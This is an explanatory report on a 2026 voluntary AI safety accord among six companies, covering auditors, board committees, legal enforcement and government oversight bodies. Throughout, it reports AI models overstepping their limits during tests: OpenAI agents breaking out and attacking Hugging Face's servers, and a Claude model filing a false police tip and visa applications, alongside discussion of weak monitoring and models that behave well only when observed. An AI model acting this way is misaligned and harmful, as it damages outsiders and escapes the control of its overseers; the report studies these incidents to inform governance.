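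The best reply to Wheeler is that fixed rules on AI would go out of date quickly. A regulator writing detailed rules in 2023 would probably have concentrated on chatbots that give people dangerous information. It might well have omitted agents that escape from a test and attack a stranger's servers, which the models of that year could hardly do. A threshold based on computing power can also go out of date, as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. Under the accord, a company can change its controls the day after it learns something new. Some supporters of light regulation welcomed this approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves questions about the governance of frontier AI unanswered.

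This reply works well against rules that list particular tests or numbers, but is much weaker against rules about who must do what. A requirement that someone outside the product team can stop a dangerous test, or that a company must warn the owner of a system its model has entered, would have made as much sense in 2023 as it does now. A middle course is for governments and companies to share a process for setting standards, as AI executives proposed at the G7 summit in 2026. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if government and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Experts could then update the standards without waiting for a legislature, and a company could not redefine them alone.

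### The warnings inside OpenAI

Internal checks can fail under pressure, as a New York Times investigation published on the day of the signing showed. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. They were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures in response.

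The reporters saw the messages, so the employees almost certainly did give the warnings. The only evidence that nothing changed afterwards is the employees' own account. It's also hard to know whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or only revealed it sooner. Even so, the employees had identified the right weakness before it led to any damage, but keeping to the schedule took priority.

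*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, reports that independent security researchers had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, the company's source code and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said that OpenAI at first brushed them off. Employees said that Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Altman was not deeply involved. This doesn't show that either Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails. But Brockman, who was one of the people in charge of security while these problems built up, also signed the accord for OpenAI, including its promise of "robust internal controls".

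OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company was committed to safety and took every report and concern seriously. He said staff had dedicated channels for raising concerns and the company acted promptly on flaws that outside researchers reported. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster, and said it had slowed some AI development. His response doesn't contradict most of the employees' account, because a company can have such channels and still overrule the staff who use them.

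Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blamed both poor security and careless training that had made the models prone to such behaviour. He said other AI companies were not much better. If he is right, other companies may have similar problems that have not become public because their emails, unlike OpenAI's, did not reach a newspaper.

Later reporting suggests that the problem was old. Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about its security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). That report followed OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Guarding a company against spies is different from monitoring a model, but both require managers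 to accept delay and inconvenience when their staff ask for it.

Written warnings also create a legal record. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the story would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued OpenAI over its agents. That legal risk gives executives a reason to act on written warnings, but also to prefer that staff don't put warnings in writing.

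## The promise of outside auditors and board committees

The accord's last two steps have an outside auditor and a committee of directors help check a company's safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators a good deal of access, more than the accord requires, and one evaluator has already published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. But the signatories have not agreed on what an auditor should check or who is qualified to do it.

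### The wording and the new deadlines

According to webindia123, the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", the same test the internal team applies in the second step. An auditor could therefore approve a weak control too, as long as it operates as intended.

The third step lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator", which are different jobs. An auditor normally examines records and interviews staff to find out whether a company follows its own procedures. An evaluator runs the models to find out what they can do and how they behave. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that neither kind of expertise automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A company that hires only one kind will keep its promise but probably miss something.

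The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the group led by the Director of National Intelligence. The meeting also cleared up which part of the government is following up on the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
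- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

All of this is still voluntary, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for the controls they will examine. The promise about directors is the weakest of the five, because each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet, according to the White House text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

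That account of the White House statement includes no auditor's name for any of the six companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already had evaluators at work. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had four weeks left, and it is unclear whether any of them had chosen an auditor or set up a new committee. Google and Meta have some experience to build on, because they took part in a pilot exercise with Anthropic and OpenAI early in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes the exercise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models. xAI and Nvidia did not take part.

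### What an audit needs

The closest comparison is the audit of a public company's accounts, which American law has required since the 1930s. Investors rely on these audits because auditors check the accounts against a standard, have access to the evidence, are independent of management and are free to report what they find, and because a bad result has consequences.

Accountants compare a company's accounts with published standards that the company did not write. Under the accord, an auditor would compare a company's controls with the company's own intentions and, from the end of January, with its own minimum standards. Desai warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. In one of her examples, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

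Some outside standards are starting to appear. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA (the professional body for American accountants) and the startup AIUC. It combines a common type of security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. The combination would probably suit a business that sells a customer-service agent better than a company testing an unreleased model that can hack.

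The signatories also didn't specify what an auditor may see. Executives who deliberately mislead a financial auditor break the law. But an AI company could show its auditor slides and a few selected logs, and claim to have completed the third step.

Today's rules on auditors' independence followed the scandal at the energy company Enron. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. It approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, and created a regulator to inspect auditors' work.

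The accord requires an "independent" auditor but includes none of these protections. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, which is one of the conflicts Desai worries about. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them. Still, Congress adopted similar rules for accountants long before anyone sold AI audits.

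A public company has to publish its auditor's opinion with its accounts and cannot edit it. If the company dismisses the auditor, it must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting. If the opinion is bad, the regulator can refuse the accounts and lenders can demand repayment. By contrast, an AI company that disliked its auditor's findings could keep them private, fix only what its directors insisted on, and hire a more lenient auditor the following year without violating any of the four steps.

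### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic went further than the accord about two weeks after signing it. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions.

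The company justifies this arrangement by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can see this material and tell the public their conclusions.

Anthropic also set conditions for its evaluators. They need expertise in frontier models, including an understanding of how a test can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being trained. They should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are more precise than anything the six companies signed.

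Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. That gives Accenture a reason to want Claude to look safe, though it doesn't make such a large firm dependent on Anthropic. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the startup that OpenAI's models had attacked in July.

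OpenAI followed in mid-November by announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR; Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive people; Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer; and Transluce, the lab that traced some of OpenAI's agents to government websites in September. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting in Transluce, which had just embarrassed it.

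Each of the four works within a scope it agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Evaluators can refuse a delay, but may find it hard to do so if they hope to keep their access.

Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said, according to EconoTimes. A second evaluator can rerun a repeatable test to check the first one's result, which helps when readers doubt either evaluator.

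Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

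The objection is fair but would be hard to act on. Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those people know one another. Applying the accountants' rules strictly might leave nobody competent to do the work, at least for a few years.

Gyges's complaint about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Amodei's September essay and Anthropic's October announcement both compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The accord doesn't give auditors that protection, since a company may replace its auditor at any time and for any reason.

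### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) give a good idea of how much an outsider can find out. In the report, published in August, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally was "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the company would notice the misalignment.

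Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will stop applying as the models improve. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

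The reviewers also read an internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

However, the reviewers relied only on that internal report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether Anthropic had omitted or overlooked something. They had agreed to the work before the new access began, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

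METR saw much more, including extensive private data, for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This review covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research beyond people's control. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning, which a company might well be reluctant to announce about itself.

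Readers could check less of this work than of the October review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

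Financial auditors keep their working papers private too. People accept this because investors can sue the auditors and a regulator inspects them. No regulator inspects METR's work, so readers have to rely mostly on its reputation and its willingness to publish conclusions that Anthropic may not like.

An outside evaluator can also make a company look harder at its own records. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, before METR had examined anything, staff gathering transcripts to share with it found a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

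### What a committee of directors can do

Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but no comparable duties to a stranger whose server a model breaks into. A safety committee still has considerable freedom, because courts in Delaware, where most of the signatories are incorporated, rarely overrule directors who make an informed decision in good faith. The committee could either delay a profitable model or approve its release if it believed that choice was good for the company in the long run.

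Directors are more exposed to liability if they ignore a central risk altogether. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Such suits usually fail, but the case gives an AI company's directors a selfish reason to set up the committee in the fourth step. Any auditor's report they receive also becomes evidence of what they knew.

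The accord doesn't define an "independent" committee. Stock exchange rules generally treat directors as independent if they have no significant relationship with the company beyond their board seat, and owning shares doesn't usually disqualify them. Under those rules, a director with a fortune in company stock could chair the committee, even though Anthropic doesn't want its outside evaluators to hold any.

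The signatories' boards also answer to different people. Nvidia has the most conventional arrangement, with one vote per share, so ordinary investors can replace its directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together hold about half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. A committee at any of these three companies would struggle to overrule the founders for long, since its members need the founders' votes to keep their seats.

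Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. A trust whose members own no Anthropic shares can choose a majority of the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release over safety concerns.

OpenAI therefore had a committee roughly like the one in the fourth step well before its models attacked Hugging Face. The committee also existed when executives told worried employees that testing had to move quickly, though it's unclear whether the employees' warnings ever reached it. The accord might help a little, because the committee would receive reports from the teams that run the controls as well as from auditors. Those teams could then tell the directors about a problem without relying on an executive to pass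 it on.

Meta already has a stronger version of the last two steps for privacy. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The settlement required an independent privacy committee on the board and limited Zuckerberg's power over its membership. It also required an outside assessor whom the commission could approve or remove, whereas Meta's AI auditor will answer only to Meta.

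### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, before the accord, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The company described this and similar cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The tip did little harm, but a more believable one could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

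Under the first step, Anthropic would have had to ensure that its models did not access technical systems in unintended ways. Filling in a public form probably counts as unintended access, even though it isn't hacking. The accord might not have applied, however, because it addresses companies that train and deploy "frontier models", and the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025 that was well behind the frontier by July. If the accord did apply, full compliance would have prevented the tip. In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which would stop a model from sending such a tip during one. But the first step doesn't mention that control or any other, and Anthropic already had controls that it presumably considered adequate.

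The internal team in the second step had the best chance of shortening the delay. It could have had an agent submit a form to a dummy website, then timed how long the monitoring software took to raise an alarm. If no alarm came within a week, the team would have known about the weakness before the police did. But the team would have had to think of testing for something so minor, and in the summer of 2026 people checking for misbehaviour were mostly looking for break-ins.

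An outside auditor would have been unlikely to find the tip. An auditor who read 10,000 transcripts chosen at random from the 481 million that Anthropic searched would have had about a 1 in 48,000 chance of seeing any particular one. The auditor would have done better to ask which tests could reach the internet and how quickly the company noticed when a model misused that access. Asking this in the spring might have prompted Anthropic to fix the problem before July. An auditor who started in August would have been too late to prevent the tip, and would have reported the problem to Anthropic's board rather than to the police.

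The board committee would have come last. Many boards meet only every few months, so the committee might not have met between the tip and its discovery. It could have helped most by adopting a rule in advance that Anthropic must notify anyone affected by a model's actions within a few days of finding out. That would have dealt with part of the police's complaint. But the fourth step doesn't require such a rule, and none of the four steps requires a company to tell the victim.

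Pressure to report came from the government instead. In another incident, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported on 13 October that this prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first action. The group told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. An instruction like this would have helped the Philadelphia police more than anything in the accord, but a company can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic took most of the summer to notice the tip.

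## What happens if a company breaks its promise

A company that broke the accord would probably face no direct legal penalty. Trump said the accord would be "morally binding", according to Rugaber and colleagues, but it contains no penalties and names no enforcer. The promise could still matter in court if a company lied about keeping it, or if one of its models hurt someone. The Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials following up on the accord, has issued deadlines and warnings but doesn't seem to have its own power to punish companies.

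Suppose one of the six companies still has no external auditor on 1 January 2027, the day after the deadline it agreed with the Force. The accord has drawn little legal commentary beyond Connor Martin's criticism of the words "believe" and "should", so working out who could act against the company mostly means applying general legal rules to the text.

### Contract law

A contract normally requires definite terms, an intention to be legally bound, and something each side gives in return for the other's promise. The accord is weak on all three. The signatories wrote what they "believe each company should" do, and Trump promised them nothing in exchange. His phrase "morally binding" would help a company argue that nobody intended a legal obligation. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that in October the Force's leaders referred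 to a "memorandum of understanding" with the AI companies. They presumably meant the accord, and officials often use that label for agreements they don't expect a court to enforce.

It would be hard to show that the government refrained from regulating the companies in exchange for the four steps. Trump had promised that morning not to limit AI development, and he attached no conditions.

American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. In 2009 a federal appeals court let a woman sue Yahoo on this basis, because an employee had assured her the company would remove fake profiles her former boyfriend had posted. Yahoo had made that promise to her personally, whereas the signatories of the accord addressed nobody in particular. Members of the public also can't usually enforce a company's agreement with the government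 unless the two sides meant to give them that right.

### Deceptive statements to the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices even when there is no contract. These practices include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The commission has long treated published privacy policies as promises, and it brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy frameworks agreed between the United States and Europe. In January 2024 its staff warned AI companies that breaking their promises about privacy and confidentiality could violate the law. The warning concerned customers' data, but the same reasoning would apply to promises about safety.

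An opinion about what companies "should" do is hard to prove false. The commitments of 3 December are easier to check, because a company either has an auditor by the end of the year or doesn't. Even so, missing the deadline might not count as deception if the company had intended to meet it. The case for deception would be stronger if a company announced that it had an independent auditor when it had only hired a consultant to help design its controls.

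For a first offence, the commission usually obtains an order barring the company from repeating it, and can seek fines if the company violates the order. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle allegations that it had violated a 2012 order. A company's first broken promise about AI safety could therefore cost it little.

The commission might also be reluctant to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the Force's leaders, and Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. Ferguson would have political reasons not to accuse a company of breaking an agreement that the president had signed and praised, though he might do it if the company embarrassed the White House.

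States have similar laws and can enforce them without federal permission. California matters most, because five of the six companies have their headquarters there. In 2002 the state's highest court let an activist sue Nike over allegedly false public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million. Voters have since limited private lawsuits under the law to people who lost money themselves, but that limit doesn't apply to the state's attorney general.

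### Misleading investors

Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement if it concerned something important, the company made it knowingly or recklessly, and it cost them money. No lawyer seems to have published an analysis of the accord under securities law, but courts have dealt with similar wording.

In a 2015 case about the drug supplier Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. An executive who told investors "we believe our controls are robust" after dismissing staff warnings might therefore have misled them. The accord's own sentence is safer for the companies because it is an opinion about what companies ought to do.

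The Securities and Exchange Commission's case against SolarWinds shows that specific statements carry more legal risk than vague ones. Russian hackers had used the company's software to break into government agencies, and the commission accused SolarWinds of misleading investors about its security. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed claims about a statement on the company's website, which included specific assertions about passwords and access to systems that staff allegedly knew were untrue. The commission dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. "Robust internal controls" is probably too vague to support a similar claim, but a statement that a named firm tests those controls every quarter would be specific enough.

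The risk is greatest for a company selling shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in September. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue the company over an important falsehood in its registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A company that said in this document that it followed all four of the accord's steps would take on a legal risk that the accord itself doesn't create. These suits compensate shareholders, but not other people harmed by a model, such as the owner of a server it damaged.

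### Negligence

That stranger could sue for negligence, where the accord's weak wording matters least. The plaintiff would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and caused the damage by failing to take reasonable precautions. When courts decide what is reasonable, they often look at what other companies in the industry do. The leaders of six major AI companies signed a statement that "each company should" have an outside auditor, so a company without one would struggle to argue that audits are excessive. A lawyer could also use the statement against Microsoft or Amazon, which didn't sign it.

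The accord would only be evidence, though. Courts generally don't treat a company's own rules as the legal standard, partly because that would discourage companies from writing them. Following industry custom isn't a complete defence either. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. A company could likewise follow all four steps and still lose if it had left out a cheap, obvious precaution.

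Causation would probably be harder to prove. A company without an auditor could argue that an auditor wouldn't have spotted the problem, and that would often be true. Many states also restrict negligence suits over purely financial losses, which may be most of what a hacked company suffers. As with securities law, there seems to be no published analysis of how a court would treat the accord in a negligence suit.

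### Government contracts

The government is also a customer, and could stop buying from a company that broke its promise. The Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic's models a security risk shows that officials are willing to put this kind of pressure on an AI company. However, the accord doesn't make the four steps a condition of any contract, and dropping a company's models would disrupt the agencies that depend on them.

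After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the director of FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, said companies that can't quickly fix dangerous flaws shouldn't sell to agencies. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that some companies had complained that they lacked the resources to fix such flaws within days. The director's warning was about software flaws, but an agency could similarly require its suppliers to have an auditor.

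If it did, the promise would have legal force. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims to get government money can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations, first brought by a former employee, that it had misled agencies about its cybersecurity. Employee lawsuits would be especially useful against AI companies, because their staff are the people most likely to know that an audit was a sham.

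### The Super Intelligence Force

The plan for political supervision was vague at first. Trump proposed an "AI Force" on 19 September. Four days later, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), who work on threats to infrastructure at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, wrote in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* that the details remained unclear. They warned that a new organisation would achieve little without "clear objectives, authorities and accountability". On 29 September Trump promised a committee of about ten people and someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social.

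Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, chairs the Force. He leads it with Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. Carter also lists Vance and Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

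The Force has six members rather than ten, and Trump doesn't appear to have said publicly that it is the committee he promised. But it is doing the committee's job. Clayton said its first official meeting built on the accord, and Stan reports that he runs a working group on the accord with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. No separate ten-person committee seems to exist. Most likely, Trump gave the task to the Force he had already been planning, and Clayton became the promised overseer.

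In his announcement, however, Trump gave the Force the job of keeping America ahead in AI as well as protecting Americans' interests. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). An overseer who thinks delay is dangerous may be slow to punish a company whose safety work has fallen behind.

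Trump didn't specify the Force's powers when he announced it. Published accounts cite no statute behind it, and its authority seems to come from his announcement and a charter its members adopted on 15 October. A president can tell officials to work together without asking Congress, but he can't give them new power over private companies that way. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Force can ask a company to hire an auditor, but it could compel the company to do so only through powers some agency already has.

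Clayton expects the rules to develop through discussion, as rules have in other industries. His example was the risk models that financial companies developed with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those agencies could penalise a company that stopped cooperating, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

The Force issued its first public demand on 9 October, before it had a charter. Besides telling AI companies to report incidents, its leaders told them to repair any harm, and called this "not optional" and a "critical national security obligation". An Anthropic model had prompted the demand by submitting 20 visa applications, none of which the State Department had processed. Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders didn't explain how they would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. Gold describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration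 to exert more power over AI companies.

The leaders also cited the "memorandum of understanding" in the same statement to support their demand, although the accord is voluntary and none of its four steps requires a company to report incidents to the government. A court would probably not accept that reasoning, but a company might still comply to avoid a dispute with officials who could investigate it or influence its federal contracts.

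Members were more cautious at the meeting on 15 October. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. They asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Michael took on the job of building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the charter also started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counted from 15 October, that period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline the companies accepted in December.

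### What prosecutors may ask

The Force is connected to the Justice Department, which can take companies to court. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November the department created its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's main link to the Force. On 3 December Attorney General Todd Blanche issued guidance, prepared with that task force, on how prosecutors should judge companies that develop or use AI.

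Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme, meaning its arrangements for preventing and detecting crime, when they decide whether to charge it. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to look at how well the programme worked at the time of the offence and how well it works when they make the decision. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that Blanche's memo adds questions about AI and refers to the accord's promise of rigorous internal controls. Robinson (2026) notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memo treats the accord as informative.

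This gives the accord a small legal role. If prosecutors were investigating a company for a crime, they could ask why it had agreed to hire an auditor and then hadn't done so. They would also ask whether its records "permit a reliable account" of what people had told the AI system to do and what the system did. According to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, encouraged companies to limit what their agents may do, monitor them in real time and "welcome independent testing".

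But there has to be an offence first. Blanche wrote that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations", and that an AI system's unexpected behaviour isn't enough by itself to make a company criminally liable. Federal hacking law mostly punishes intentional break-ins, so a company whose model escaped from a test by accident probably hasn't committed that crime, however poor its controls were. According to Robinson, the memo also allows prosecutors to find a company's controls deficient, but under most statutes that finding wouldn't establish criminal intent.

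The memo may do more to reward careful companies than to punish careless ones. Prosecutors can give a company credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent a crime, and detecting the problem early enough to fix and report it counts strongly in the company's favour. A general counsel seeking money for the accord's internal team could now argue that the team might help the company avoid charges.

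Some doubt that the department will apply the guidance evenly. Andrew Weissmann, a former head of its fraud section, complained on 4 December that it was "plainly NOT applying" the guidance to Nvidia. He objected that Blanche had called Nvidia a good corporate citizen although the department had no completed or publicly known investigation of the company, and he alleged that Nvidia had never had a chief compliance officer. His complaint doesn't show that Nvidia committed a crime, and prosecutors would normally use the guidance only in an investigation. But they may be less inclined to investigate a signatory if the attorney general vouches for it in public.

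### Liability or reputation

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks promises of this kind can't work. He told the Associated Press on the day of the signing that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a fundamental change in the race between companies can reduce AI's risks and harms to Americans. He argues that the race leads developers to make unsafe decisions while the public suffers the consequences.

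The three remedies deal with different parts of that problem. Liability would make a company pay for damage to outsiders, giving it a financial reason to prevent that damage. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, and compensation comes too late for a catastrophe, so regulation would have to stop some risks in advance. Even with both, companies would still feel some pressure to hurry if each expected a less careful rival to win. Coxon complained of this pressure when he left Anthropic, and it is why Amodei wanted companies to slow down together.

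People who trust voluntary measures more can reply that companies already have strong reasons to be careful. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that might break into a supplier's server, and a serious accident could lead Congress to pass much stricter laws than the industry wants. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra though no law required it to, and Anthropic invited evaluators whose reports it couldn't veto. Even Cilluffo and Sellers, who want enforceable limits, credit American developers with responding to new risks by becoming more open, strengthening safeguards and sometimes pausing. These examples count against Pascal's use of the word "only".

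But reputation works best when a company harms its own customers and they find out. OpenAI's models were not working for Hugging Face, and outsiders often learned of that summer's incidents months later. Customers who did find out had few obviously safer alternatives, since four of the six signatories had disclosed break-ins. Fear of regulation was also weak in September, when Trump was promising not to restrict AI. It should be stronger from January, when Democrats take control of Congress, although Trump can veto the bills they pass.

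Pascal is probably right about the most dangerous decisions, where a company might gain a great deal by moving fast and the victims would be strangers. But publicity might be enough to get companies to do something as simple as hiring an auditor. The Force could publish a list on 1 January of which companies had hired one, without any new legal power.

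## The government's own testing of AI models before release

The federal government also has its own scheme for testing powerful AI models before release, which Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, nearly four months before the companies signed the accord. Companies take part voluntarily. The order's tests cover only how well a model can hack, and the government has published neither the tests nor the detailed rules. Also in June, though, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models so tightly that the company withdrew them for 19 days. The accord doesn't appear to have changed any of this.

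### From Biden's agreements to the Mythos alarm

Federal testing of this kind began under Joe Biden. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department. The institute worked on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It could examine a model but couldn't stop its release. The agreements were separate from the voluntary commitments of 2023 and from Biden's executive order that year, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government.

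Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Soon afterwards he told officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced models, as Klare recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The testing agreements survived, but the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety".

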